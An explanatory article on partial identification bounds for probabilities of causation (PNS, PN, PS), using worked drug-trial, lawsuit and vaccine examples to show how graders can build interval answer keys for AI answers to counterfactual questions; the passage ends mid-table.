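# Grading AI answers to counterfactual questions with partial identification bounds

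## Why data give a range for a counterfactual probability

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, a user might ask an AI system how likely it is that a patient who took a drug and survived would have died without it. A tester can grade the answer to an ordinary probability question by comparing it with the correct value, but usually can't calculate a single correct value for a counterfactual one, even with excellent data from a large clinical trial. The trial data rule out some probabilities but are consistent with an interval of others. Partial identification is the branch of statistics and econometrics that studies such intervals, so it is the natural place to look for an answer key.

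### Two outcomes, one of them always hidden

Statisticians usually express the question in terms of potential outcomes: the outcome a patient would have with the treatment (Y_x) and the outcome the same patient would have without it (Y_x'). Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the formal idea to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and the name to Donald Rubin. On this account, each patient has both outcomes from the start, and the treatment only determines which one we observe. If a patient takes the drug, we observe Y_x and can never observe Y_x'.

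A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can see the next day whether it rained, but no later observation can settle a counterfactual in this way. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use the example of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. Both events are known, and the uncertainty is about whether the aspirin caused her recovery. Doctors are in the same position. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses that they do not know a treatment's effect on an individual patient beforehand and still do not know it after seeing the outcome.

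"Without the drug" could mean with a placebo, a rival drug or no care at all, and Dawid and colleagues point out that the question is precise only once someone has specified the alternative. The notation and the standard definitions treat each potential outcome as a definite yes or no. Greenland and Robins call this a simplification, since one could instead assign each patient a probability of surviving under each treatment.

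When the outcome is survival, each patient has one of four response types, defined by their pair of potential outcomes with and without the drug. Some patients would survive either way, and some would die either way. The drug benefits those who would survive only with it and harms those who would survive only without it. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* attributes this classification to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. The outcome in that paper was a disease, so its labels run from "doomed" to "immune".

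Four probabilities describe how common the types are, among everybody or within some group. Here x means treated and x' untreated, while y means survival and y' death, so y_x means "survives if treated" and y'_x' means "dies if untreated". The first three definitions come from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), and the fourth reverses the first.

- Among all patients, the fraction who survive if treated and die if untreated is the probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(y_x, y'_x'). When the outcome is a good one, as here, PNS also goes by the name "probability of benefit".
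- Among treated survivors, the fraction who would have died without the treatment is the probability of necessity: PN = P(y'_x' | x, y).
- Among untreated patients who died, the fraction who would have survived with the treatment is the probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x', y').
- Among all patients, the fraction who die if treated and survive if untreated is the probability of harm: P(y'_x, y_x').

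The answer to the question about the surviving patient is PN. He took the drug and lived, so he either benefits or always survives, and PN is the chance that he benefits. PNS is the chance of benefiting among all patients. A patient who benefits either is treated and survives (x, y) or is untreated and dies (x', y'), so Tian and Pearl write PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS.

Experimental and observational data both bear on these quantities. In an experiment, researchers assign the treatment at random, and the survival rates in the two arms give P(y_x) and P(y_x'), the rates the whole population would show if everybody got the drug and if nobody did. Observational data record which treatment people chose and what happened to them afterwards, which gives joint frequencies such as P(x, y), the share of people who took the drug and survived. Comparing the two groups directly can mislead because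 people who choose a drug may differ from people who decline it. An experiment avoids this problem, but *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental* (Deja, 2026) describes how it identifies each of the two rates without identifying how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person.

### One trial, two populations

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) uses a made-up trial to show how much this gap matters. In the trial, 490 of 1,000 men who get a drug against a deadly disease survive, compared with 210 of 1,000 who do not get it. So P(y_x) = 0.49 and P(y_x') = 0.21, and the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points on average. What share of men does the drug save?

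The share of men who benefit from the drug may be 28%. Suppose 21% of men would survive with or without the drug, 28% would survive only if they took it, 51% would die either way, and the drug harms nobody. Then 49% (21 + 28) would survive if all of them took the drug, and 21% would survive if none did.

In another possible population, nobody would survive both with and without the drug. The drug benefits 49%, who survive only if they take it, and harms 21%, who survive only if they don't. The other 30% die either way. The trial would have the same results as before, with 49% surviving on the drug and 21% surviving without it.

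| Response type | With drug | Without drug | First population | Second population | If a share b benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | survives | survives | 21% | 0% | 0.49 − b |
| Benefits | survives | dies | 28% | 49% | b |
| Harmed | dies | survives | 0% | 21% | b − 0.28 |
| Never | dies | dies | 51% | 30% | 0.79 − b |

A patient would want to know which population he was in, because the drug is harmless in one and kills about one man in five in the other. Mueller and Pearl also give a starker example, a trial in which 10% die in each arm. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of the population and kill another 10%.

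The last column of the table shows what else could produce the 49% and the 21%. Let b be the share who benefit. Survivors in the treated arm either benefit or always survive, so the always-survivors make up 0.49 − b. Survivors in the untreated arm are the always-survivors plus the men the drug would harm, so the harmed share is 0.21 − (0.49 − b), or b − 0.28. Everyone else, 0.79 − b, never survives. None of these shares can be negative, so b must be at least 0.28 for the harmed share and at most 0.49 for the always-survivors. The other two shares are never negative within those limits, so PNS lies between 0.28 and 0.49. The two populations are at the two ends of this range.

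Dawid and colleagues fill in the same kind of table for Ann. In their aspirin trial, 30% of people recover with the drug and 12% recover without it, so the share of people whom aspirin cures is between 18% and 30%.

For any trial with a yes-or-no outcome the rule is:

max(0, P(y_x) − P(y_x')) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y_x), 1 − P(y_x'))

If more people survive with the drug than without it, the share who benefit must be at least as large as the difference, which gives the lower bound. People who benefit survive when treated and die when untreated, so their share cannot exceed either the survival rate among the treated or the death rate among the untreated, which gives the upper bound. Tian and Pearl derived the rule by linear programming, treating the shares of the types as unknowns and finding the smallest and largest PNS that the trial's rates permit. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When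 Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the underlying mathematics to the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet, who in 1951 worked out what can be inferred about a joint distribution from two separate ones, and before him to the logician George Boole in 1854.

Mueller and Pearl show that the probability of harm equals PNS minus the average effect, so it rises and falls with PNS. In the trial with rates of 49% and 21%, it therefore ranges from 0 to 0.21.

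The width of the range equals the smallest of four rates, the survival rate and the death rate in each arm, which here is 0.21. The range is widest when the rates are 50% in both arms. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from web design in which half of all users click whichever version of a page they see. The new version may affect nobody, or it may win over half the users and lose the other half. The range narrows to a single number only when everybody in one arm has the same outcome. Question writers will therefore get narrower ranges from trials with very rare or very common outcomes than from trials with outcomes near 50%.

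The difficulty remains when outcomes are more detailed than life or death. *Counterfactual harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) describes a hypothetical tuberculosis trial. Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. On strong antibiotics, half end up with a highly drug-resistant infection and half recover with side effects. The paper gives two ways to pair each patient's untreated outcome with their outcome on antibiotics, both consistent with the trial. The share of patients who do better on the antibiotics than off them is half under one pairing and two-thirds under the other.

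### Identified sets and sharp bounds

A quantity is point-identified when the data distribution and the assumptions allow only one value for it. The average effect in the drug trial is point-identified at 0.28, but PNS is not. Its identified set, the set of all values consistent with the data distribution and the assumptions, is the interval from 0.28 to 0.49. The endpoints are called the bounds.

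Every value between the bounds also belongs to the set. If 35% benefit, 14% always survive, the drug harms 7% and 44% never survive, then the trial again shows 49% survival with the drug and 21% without it. The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more informative data or stronger assumptions, because for each value inside them there is a population that would have produced the same results.

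Bounds can be correct without being sharp. Someone who noticed only that the people who benefit cannot outnumber the treated survivors would report a range from 0 to 0.49. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a set an outer region, since it contains the identified set and possibly other values. Outer regions are often easier to compute, and for some purposes they are enough. This one would make a poor answer key, because a grader using it would accept an answer of 10%, although no population in which 10% benefit could have produced the trial's results.

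The trial data don't justify picking any single value from inside the range, including the midpoint. If the two potential outcomes were statistically independent, for instance, PNS would be 0.49 × 0.79, or about 0.39. But independence is an assumption about how the two outcomes are related within one person, which the trial doesn't determine.

For the surviving patient, the relevant range is the range of PN, which depends on how he came to take the drug. Suppose he was in the trial and was assigned the drug at random. In the first population, there are 21 always-survivors among the treated survivors for every 28 who benefit, so PN is 28/49, or about 57%. In the second population, every treated survivor benefits, so PN is 100%. The answer for him is therefore between 57% and 100%. Dawid and colleagues use the same step to get from 18% and 30% to a probability between 60% and 100% that aspirin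 cured Ann, provided that she resembles the people in the trial and that her taking the aspirin gives no extra information about how she would respond.

If he instead chose the drug himself, the trial alone places no limits on PN, as Tian and Pearl note. In the first population, for example, PN is 0 if the only men who choose the drug are ones who would survive anyway, and 1 if the only men who choose it are ones who benefit. The trial results are the same in both cases because participants don't choose their treatment. Observational data from the same population can narrow the range for both PN and PNS. A question that says only that the patient "took the drug" omits whether he chose it, which the answer depends on.

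### Why a larger trial would not help

Having more patients would not remove the range for PNS. With 1,000 men in each arm, the 28-point difference in survival rates has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. With a million men in each arm, that margin would shrink to roughly a tenth of a point. The data would still allow any PNS from 0.28 to 0.49, though the researchers would know those two bounds very precisely.

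Econometricians have long distinguished sampling error from identification problems. Manski traces the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed asking what would remain undetermined if one already knew the full distribution of the observations. Whatever remains is an identification problem, and in Manski's words such problems "cannot be resolved by collecting more data", only by collecting better data. Greenland and Robins point out that randomization can by chance put healthier men in one arm. That is a sampling problem, and it shrinks as the arms grow. But however large the arms are, randomization doesn't show how a man in one arm would have fared in the other. Real trials have both problems, so Kallus adds a margin for sampling error to the bounds.

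### What this leaves the grader

Someone grading an AI system's answer about the trial participant cannot use a single number as the key. If the key were 75%, a system that answered 65% would lose marks even though 65% fits the trial data just as well. But many answers are still inconsistent with the data. An answer of 40% would mean that 60% of the treated survivors, or about 29% of all the men, would survive with or without the drug, when only 21% survive without it. An answer of 28% fails for the same reason, and is an easy mistake because 28% is the average effect and a possible value of PNS. The range for PN extends to 100%, so on this question a grader can catch only answers that are too low. On a question about PNS from the same trial, the grader can catch errors in both directions. An answer of 20% is too low to account for the extra survivors, and 55% would mean that the drug saves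 more men than survive on it.

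## Computing bounds from an experiment combined with observational data

A trial and observational data together can often limit PN for a patient who chose his own treatment, but neither can alone. Tian and Pearl derived the sharp bounds on PNS, PN and PS given both kinds of data on one population. The formulas use six frequencies, two from the experiment and four from the observational data, and apply to any question with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome.

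### Eight groups of people

Observational data show whether people take the treatment when free to choose. Tian and Pearl therefore split each of the four response types into takers and avoiders, which makes eight groups. The unknowns are the groups' shares of the population. In the labels below, the first digit is 1 if members of the group have the outcome when treated, the second is 1 if they have it when untreated, and the third is 1 if they take the treatment when free to choose.

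| Outcome when treated | Outcome when untreated | Takers | Avoiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | p111 | p110 |
| yes | no | p101 | p100 |
| no | yes | p011 | p010 |
| no | no | p001 | p000 |

Combining the treatment taken, the actual outcome and the two potential outcomes would give sixteen groups, but half of them are impossible because a person's actual outcome must equal their potential outcome under the choice they made, whether they took the treatment or avoided it. Statisticians call this requirement consistency.

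The rules of probability and the two kinds of data then restrict the unknowns:

- The eight shares add up to 1, and none of them is negative.
- The observational data give the combined size of certain pairs of groups. Takers with the outcome either would have had it anyway or have it because of the treatment, so p111 + p101 = P(x, y). In the same way, p011 + p001 = P(x, y') and p110 + p010 = P(x', y).
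- The experiment gives two larger sums, for a population in which everybody or nobody gets the treatment: p111 + p110 + p101 + p100 = P(y_x), and p111 + p110 + p011 + p010 = P(y_x').

In these terms PNS is p101 + p100, PN is p101 / P(x, y), and PS is p100 / P(x', y'). The equations and the three quantities involve only weighted sums of the unknowns, so ordinary software can find the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity exactly by linear programming. These values are the bounds for a particular set of data. To get general formulas, Tian and Pearl used a program that Alexander Balke had described in his 1995 thesis. Because the optimum of a linear program lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, Balke's program lists the corners of an equivalent problem in symbols instead of numbers.

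The procedure assumes that both samples come from the same population. The experimental rates then also apply to the people in the observational study, although nobody measured those rates there. If the samples come from different populations, the equations may have no solution.

### The formulas

The linear program implies that PNS is at least as large as every entry in the left column below and no larger than any entry in the right column. The lower bound is therefore the largest entry on the left, and the upper bound is the smallest entry on the right.

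| Lower terms for PNS | Upper terms for PNS |
|---|---|
| 0 | P(y_x) |
| P(y_x) − P(y_x') | P(y'_x') |
| P(y) − P(y_x') | P(x, y) + P(x', y') |
| P(y_x) − P(y) | P(x, y') + P(x', y) + P(y_x) − P(y_x') |

PN and PS have only two lower terms and two upper terms each. The first lower term is always 0 and the first upper term is always 1. The second terms are:

| Quantity | Second lower term | Second upper term |
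|---|---|---|
| PN | [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y) | [P(y'_x') − P(x', y')] / P(x, y) |
| PS | [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y') | [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y') |

The bounds on PN come from a subtraction that requires both studies. The experiment gives P(y_x'), the share of people who would have the outcome if nobody took the treatment. The observational data give P(x', y), the share who avoid the treatment and have the outcome. The difference, P(y_x') − P(x', y), is the share of the population who take the treatment but would have the outcome without it.

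Takers who had the outcome make up a share P(x, y) of the population. The share who would have had it anyway is at most the remainder just computed, P(y_x') − P(x', y). So the share who had the outcome because of the treatment is at least P(x, y) − [P(y_x') − P(x', y)], which simplifies to P(y) − P(y_x'). Dividing by P(x, y) gives the lower bound on PN. The upper bound comes from applying the same subtraction to people who would not have the outcome without treatment. The same argument for avoiders gives the bounds on PS.

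Two of the lower terms for PNS also have a simple interpretation. If the outcome is more common when people choose for themselves than when nobody gets the treatment, the difference P(y) − P(y_x') must come from takers in whom the treatment caused the outcome. If the outcome is more common when everybody gets the treatment than when people choose for themselves, the difference P(y_x) − P(y) must come from avoiders in whom the treatment would cause the outcome. The two differences add up to P(y_x) − P(y_x'), the lower bound from the experiment alone.

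Observational data therefore raise the lower bound on PNS only when P(y) lies outside the range between the two experimental rates. They reduce the upper bound only when P(x, y) + P(x', y') lies outside the range between P(y_x) and P(y'_x').

Tian and Pearl inferred that the bounds are sharp because a linear program finds the true optimum. Xie and Li, in *On the Tightness of Bounds for Probabilities of Causation*, prove sharpness for PNS by construction. For each of the eight terms in the PNS formula, they write out eight group shares that make PNS equal to that term. They then show that for any data, at least one of the four solutions for the lower bound has no negative shares, and likewise for the upper bound. Each end of the range is therefore the PNS of some population consistent with the data.

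### A lawsuit over a drug

Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with an invented lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the plaintiff blames the manufacturer. The manufacturer points to an experiment in which the drug raised the death rate only slightly. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A, unlike the participants in the experiment, chose the drug himself, and presents observational data. The manufacturer answers that these data may be badly biased, for instance because terminal patients might prefer a drug that relieves their symptoms.

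| | Assigned the drug | Assigned no drug | Chose the drug | Avoided the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survivors | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Here y stands for death, so PNS is the share of people whom the drug would kill. The experiment gives P(y_x) = 0.016, P(y_x') = 0.014 and P(y'_x') = 0.986. The observational study covers 2,000 people, so P(x, y) = 2/2,000 = 0.001, P(x, y') = 0.499, P(x', y) = 0.014 and P(x', y') = 0.486. The overall death rate P(y) is 30/2,000, or 0.015.

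- For PNS, the four lower terms are 0, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, and the largest is 0.002. The four upper terms are 0.016, 0.986, 0.487 and 0.515, and the smallest is 0.016.
- For PN, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1. The second upper term is (0.986 − 0.486) / 0.001 = 500, so the upper bound is also 1.
- For PS, the lower bound is (0.016 − 0.015) / 0.486, or about 0.002, and the upper bound is (0.016 − 0.001) / 0.486, or about 0.031.

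The drug certainly killed Mr. A if the rates are exact. If none of the 2,000 people had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. The avoiders already account for 28 deaths, so no taker would have died without the drug. The drug must therefore have killed both takers who died, including Mr. A.

If all 2,000 people took the drug, 1.6% of them, or 32, would die. Two of these are the takers who died, so the other 30 are avoiders. Without the drug, 28 avoiders died. The data don't show how many of those 28 are also among the 30, so PNS and PS remain ranges.

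| Response type | Takers | Avoiders, if the 28 are among the 30 | Avoiders, if the 28 and the 30 are different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies either way | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Dies only with the drug | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Dies only without the drug | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Survives either way | 998 | 970 | 942 |

The drug would kill between 4 and 32 of the 2,000 people, which gives the range for PNS. Of the 972 avoiders who survived, it would have killed between 2 and 30, which gives the range for PS.

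A court that saw only the experiment might calculate the excess risk ratio, the share of the death rate on the drug that is in excess of the rate without it. The ratio is (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125, which suggests only a one-in-eight chance that the drug killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked for a relative risk above 2, which guarantees a PN above one half if takers and avoiders would respond alike. The relative risk here is 0.016/0.014, or about 1.14, so the plaintiff would lose.

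The ratio is misleading because it comes from people who were randomly assigned to the drug. Some of them were terminal patients, and their deaths make the drug look like a minor cause. But terminal patients in this population avoid the drug when they have a choice, contrary to what the manufacturer suggested. Mr. A chose the drug, so he was not terminal.

The observational data alone would be even more misleading. Only 0.2% of takers died, compared with 2.8% of avoiders, so the drug looks protective. The excess risk ratio from these rates is −13. Tian and Pearl show that the lower bound on PN equals this ratio plus a correction for the difference between takers and avoiders, [P(y | x') − P(y_x')] / P(x, y), where P(y | x') is the death rate among avoiders. The correction is (0.028 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 14, so the lower bound is −13 + 14 = 1. Dividing by the small share of people who took the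 drug and died magnifies any difference in the rates, which also makes the result sensitive to sampling error.

In this example, the experiment alone bounds PNS between 0.002 and 0.016, and adding the observational data does not narrow that range. How useful the observational data are depends on the counterfactual question.

The conference version of the paper adds a Mr. B, who avoided the drug, survived and is thinking of starting it. His risk is PS, which could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.1%. He estimates it at 0.2% because 2 in 1,000 takers died, while the usual advice would be to trust the experiment, which gives 1.6%. Tian and Pearl reject both figures because neither study's rate is specific to people who avoided the drug and survived. Using PS as his risk assumes that his susceptibility to the drug stays the same between the study and his decision, which they find reasonable in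 medicine and less so in economics. A grader would still have to accept 1.6%, because it lies inside the range. Whether 0.2% passes would depend on rounding, because the lower bound is 0.206% before rounding.

### How much observational data narrow the range

Ang Li and Judea Pearl calculate the average gain for PNS in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*. They imagine a researcher who has finished an experiment and is deciding whether to pay for an observational study. For the lower bound, they assume that P(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range that the experiment permits. The expected rise is then the square of the smallest of the four rates (the outcome rate and its complement in each arm) divided by a sum:

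min(P(y_x), P(y'_x), P(y_x'), P(y'_x'))² / min(P(y_x) + P(y_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y'_x'))

For the upper bound they assume instead that P(x, y) + P(x', y') is equally likely to fall anywhere in its own permitted range. The expected fall has the same numerator, divided by the smaller of P(y_x) + P(y'_x') and P(y'_x) + P(y_x'). Applying the two formulas to several pairs of rates gives:

| Outcome rate treated, untreated | PNS from the experiment alone | Average rise of lower bound | Average fall of upper bound |
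|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 53%, 48% | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 49%, 21% | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10%, 90% | 0 to 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The gains are largest when both rates are near 50%, where the range from the experiment is also widest. The last two columns rest on separate assumptions, so adding them is a mistake. With rates of 50% in both arms, the sum would be 0.50, the full width of the range, which would mean that every observational study determined PNS exactly. The averages also depend on assuming a uniform distribution, and the paper acknowledges that the real distribution is unknown.

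The rates of 53% and 48% come from the paper's simulated vaccine trial, in which y means a person stays free of the virus. In the observational study that follows, 14% of people are vaccinated and stay free of the virus, 30% are vaccinated and catch it, 6% are unvaccinated and stay free of it, and 50% are unvaccinated and catch it. So only 20% stay free of the virus when people choose for themselves, far below either experimental rate. This raises the lower bound to 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33. The upper bound falls to 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41, and the range narrows from a width of 0.47 to 0.08.

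Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, because it protects at least a third of people. But the average effect is only 5 percentage points, so the same figures imply that 28% to 36% of people would catch the virus only if vaccinated. Observational data can therefore narrow the range greatly and still leave the interpretation open. Someone who writes test questions with invented data can choose an observational table that makes the range as narrow as the test requires.

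### Several treatments and several outcomes

Many questions involve more than two treatments or outcomes. For example, a cancer patient may be choosing among three treatments, each of which could cure him, kill him or do nothing. The linear program extends directly to such cases. With n treatments and m outcomes, there are mⁿ response types and n possible choices, so the program has n × mⁿ unknowns. That is 8 for two treatments and two outcomes, 81 for three of each, 1,024 for four of each and 15,625 for five of each.

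Ordinary solvers can handle programs of these sizes, and the resulting bounds are sharp. A grader with one question and one set of data needs only a lower and an upper bound, so solving the program directly is usually the safest method. Formulas become useful for larger cases (ten treatments and ten outcomes would mean 100 billion unknowns) and for seeing how the bounds depend on the data.

*Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives formulas for any number of treatments and outcomes. In the simplest useful case, we know a person's treatment and outcome and want to know how they would have fared under one alternative treatment. Suppose Bob took a job-search course at institute A and failed to find work. Would he have succeeded at institute C? Of the people who chose C, 96% found jobs, but in the experiment only 50.3% of those assigned to C did.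 People who chose C and succeeded make up 49.9% of the whole population, so about 0.4% of the population chose something else and would have succeeded at C. People who, like Bob, chose A and failed make up 9.8% of the population. At most 0.4/9.8 of them, or about 4.2% using unrounded inputs, would therefore have succeeded at C. For institute B, the same formula gives a range from 72% to 100%.

Questions about several potential outcomes at once are harder. In another example, the cancer patient asks how likely it is that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure him. In the experiment, these three results occur in 71%, 61% and 63% of the relevant patients. A system that multiplied the three rates would answer 27%, but the upper bound is 9.9%. This is because anyone who fits the description must have had the matching result under the treatment he chose,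 and only 89 of the 900 patients in the observational study did (7 who chose surgery, 10 who chose chemotherapy and 72 who chose radiation).

For these joint questions, Li and Pearl build each bound from the bounds for questions with one fewer potential outcome. The ranges are valid, meaning they always contain the sharp range, but Li and Pearl acknowledge that they may be too wide. Only the formula used for Bob is sharp. In 1,000 simulated cases with two treatments and three outcomes, the average width was 0.228.

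In *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, Shu, Wang and Li (2025) replace the step-by-step construction with closed formulas that a user can evaluate directly from the frequencies. In an example about three soft drinks, the older method gives bounds of 0.428 to 0.588, and theirs gives 0.509 to 0.588. They describe their bounds as tight (sharp) and report that the formulas matched the linear program exactly for three and four values.

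The evidence for sharpness in general is weaker. The proofs show only that each term can be reached in special cases, such as when one of the rates is zero, but sharpness requires a population at each end of the range for every possible set of data. Xie and Li, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, write that the tightness of these bounds "remains unknown".

Published examples also need checking before anyone uses them as answer keys. Shu and colleagues discuss a woman in fair health who has never taken a certain supplement. They ask how likely it is that she would stay in fair health on one or two pills a day but fall into poor health on four. Their formula gives a joint probability of at least 0.0125. Dividing by the share of people in her position, 436/1,200, gives a lower bound of 3.4%, but the paper prints 34.4%. A grader who used the printed figure would mark every correct answer between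 3.4% and 34.4% wrong.

### Problems with more variables

A question may also involve variables besides the treatment and the outcome, such as a symptom that the drug relieves or an offer that encourages people to take it. *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) extends Tian and Pearl's approach to such questions. It uses a partial order of the variables, which the question implies, since asking what Y would have been under a different X presupposes that X comes before Y. The user therefore does not have to supply a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. The unknowns in the linear program are the probabilities of every combination of responses that each variable could have to the variables before it.

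The number of unknowns grows quickly, from 8 for two yes-or-no variables to 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Rossetto and Antonucci reduce it by merging combinations that produce the same observed values and the same answer to the question, which leaves at most 16 unknowns in the three-variable case. They prove that the bounds remain sharp and that any complete ordering consistent with the question gives the same result. Their basic program uses observational frequencies. Experimental rates are also sums of the original unknowns, so a user could add them as further equations. The merging would then have to keep separate any combinations that those equations treat differently.

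Someone who knows the causal diagram can often get a narrower range. For example, the diagram may imply that two hidden causes are independent. But the probability that two independent events both occur is the product of their probabilities, and multiplying unknowns turns the linear program into a polynomial one, which is much harder to solve. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows when a single linear program is still enough. The criterion covers diagrams in which each set of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes.

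In one of Bellot's examples, X affects W, W affects Y, one hidden cause influences X and W, and an independent one influences W and Y. With this diagram, the PNS of X for Y is between 0 and 0.60. Without it, the observational data give a range of 0 to 0.65, where the upper bound is Tian and Pearl's term P(x, y) + P(x', y'). If we remove the second hidden cause from the diagram, a linear program can still bound the average effect but can no longer bound PNS, because PNS involves Y under two treatments at once and so requires multiplying the unknown responses of W and Y.

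Bellot's Python package, partialid, applies the criterion automatically. The user supplies observational data, a question and any assumptions, and the package returns the two bounds and a flag showing whether they are sharp. When a linear program isn't enough, it uses harder kinds of optimization.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Duarte and colleagues (2024) developed the polynomial approach for general diagrams. Its optimum is in principle the sharp bound, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially. Rossetto and Antonucci note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A solver that searches only near its starting point can stop too early and return a range that is too narrow. A global solver can still provide outer limits certain to contain the sharp range if it is stopped early.

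Zaffalon and colleagues (2024) use expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables. It starts from random probabilities for the hidden causes and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's fit to the data stops improving. The user then calculates the counterfactual probability in the fitted model, repeats this from many random starting points, and reports the lowest and highest values found. Every model that fits the data exactly gives a possible value, so the reported range lies inside the sharp range. More runs can only widen the reported range, and no finite number guarantees that it reaches the ends of the sharp range.

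| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Quality of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Pearl's formulas | Experimental and observational frequencies, two treatments, two outcomes | Bounds on PNS, PN and PS | Sharp |
| Linear program solved directly | The same frequencies for a few treatments and outcomes | Two numbers | Sharp |
| Li and Pearl's formulas | The same, for any number of treatments and outcomes | Bounds built up step by step | Valid, usually not sharp |
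| Shu and colleagues' formulas | The same | Bounds from closed formulas | Valid, sharpness unproved in general |
| Rossetto and Antonucci's program | Observational frequencies and a question | Two numbers | Sharp if no diagram is known |
| Bellot's package | Observational data, a question, a diagram or other assumptions | Two numbers and a flag | Sharp when the flag confirms it |
| Polynomial program | Data, a question and a diagram | Two numbers | Sharp if the solver proves it has found the optimum |
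| Expectation-maximization | Data, a question and a diagram | Lowest and highest values found | Approximation from inside |

If a grader uses a valid but loose range, such as an outer region, it can accept answers that the data rule out. A range that lies inside the sharp range can make it fail correct answers. For example, if the sharp range is 0.28 to 0.49 and expectation-maximization reports 0.31 to 0.46, the grader will fail an answer of 0.29 that fits the data. A grader who cannot compute the sharp range can accept answers inside the narrow range, reject answers outside the wide one, and leave those in between unscored.

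## Choosing the quantity to grade, and the dispute over benefit and harm

The same data can give very different ranges for PNS, PN and PS. In the lawsuit over Mr. A's death, PN was exactly 1 and PNS was at most 0.016. A grader who used the PNS range for the question "Did the drug kill Mr. A?" would mark the only correct answer wrong. The grader therefore has to work out which quantity the question is about before computing an answer key.

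### From the wording to the quantity

The choice depends mostly on whom the question concerns. "Did the drug cause this death?" is about someone who took the drug and died, so the answer is PN, where y is death. "Would it harm someone who has avoided it?" is about people who did not take the drug and are still well, so the answer is PS. "What share of patients does it help?" is about everyone, so the answer is PNS, where y is survival.

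Answering "Should we treat this patient?" may require none of these. If the aim is to give him the best chance of survival, the average effect among patients like him is enough.

Some questions are counterfactual but don't look it. Doctors often report the "number needed to treat", the number of patients they must treat to prevent one more death, and calculate it as 1 divided by the average effect. In the trial where 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, that gives 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Mueller and Pearl object that preventing a death means saving someone who would otherwise have died, so the right divisor is PNS. With that divisor, the trial alone can only place the number needed to treat between 2.0 and 3.6.

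The usual calculation correctly gives the net fall in deaths, which can differ from the number of men saved. Treating 100 men instead of leaving them untreated means 28 fewer deaths, or one fewer for every 3.6 men treated, however many men the drug saves and kills. A question writer can avoid the ambiguity by asking either for the fall in total deaths or for the number of people saved.

### A drug that harms men but not women

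Mueller and Pearl's example also includes a trial in women, with almost the same results as the trial in men. They add a survey of 2,000 men and 2,000 women who were free to choose whether to take the drug, and 70% of each group took it.

| Survivors | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the drug | 490 of 1,000 | 489 of 1,000 |
| Assigned no drug | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| Chose the drug | 980 of 1,400 | 378 of 1,400 |
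| Avoided the drug | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |

With y for survival, the men's survey gives P(x, y) = 0.49, P(x, y') = 0.21, P(x', y) = 0.21, P(x', y') = 0.09 and P(y) = 0.70. The four lower terms for PNS are 0, 0.28, 0.49 and −0.21, and the four upper terms are 0.49, 0.79, 0.58 and 0.70. The largest lower term and the smallest upper term are both 0.49, so the drug saves 49% of men. Subtracting the average effect of 0.28 leaves 0.21, so it kills 21%.

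For women, P(x, y) is 0.189 and P(x, y') is 0.511. The figures for avoiders are the same as the men's, so P(y) = 0.399. The lower terms are 0, 0.279, 0.189 and 0.09, and the upper terms are 0.489, 0.79, 0.279 and 1. The largest lower term and the smallest upper term are both 0.279, so the drug saves 27.9% of women, and it kills none. Mueller and Pearl chose 489 survivors instead of 490 so that the two bounds would meet.

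We can see the reason for the difference by separating the people who would choose the drug from those who would avoid it. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn do this with the subtraction behind the bounds on PN. For example, 21% of all men would survive if nobody took the drug, and men who avoid it and survive account for all of that 21%. So no man who chooses the drug would survive without it.

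| Group | Share of the sex | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The men match one of the two populations that could have produced the original trial, the one in which the drug saves 49% and kills 21%. The women match the other population to within rounding, the one in which the drug harms nobody.

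This table also answers the other questions that a user might ask about the drug:

| Question | Quantity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
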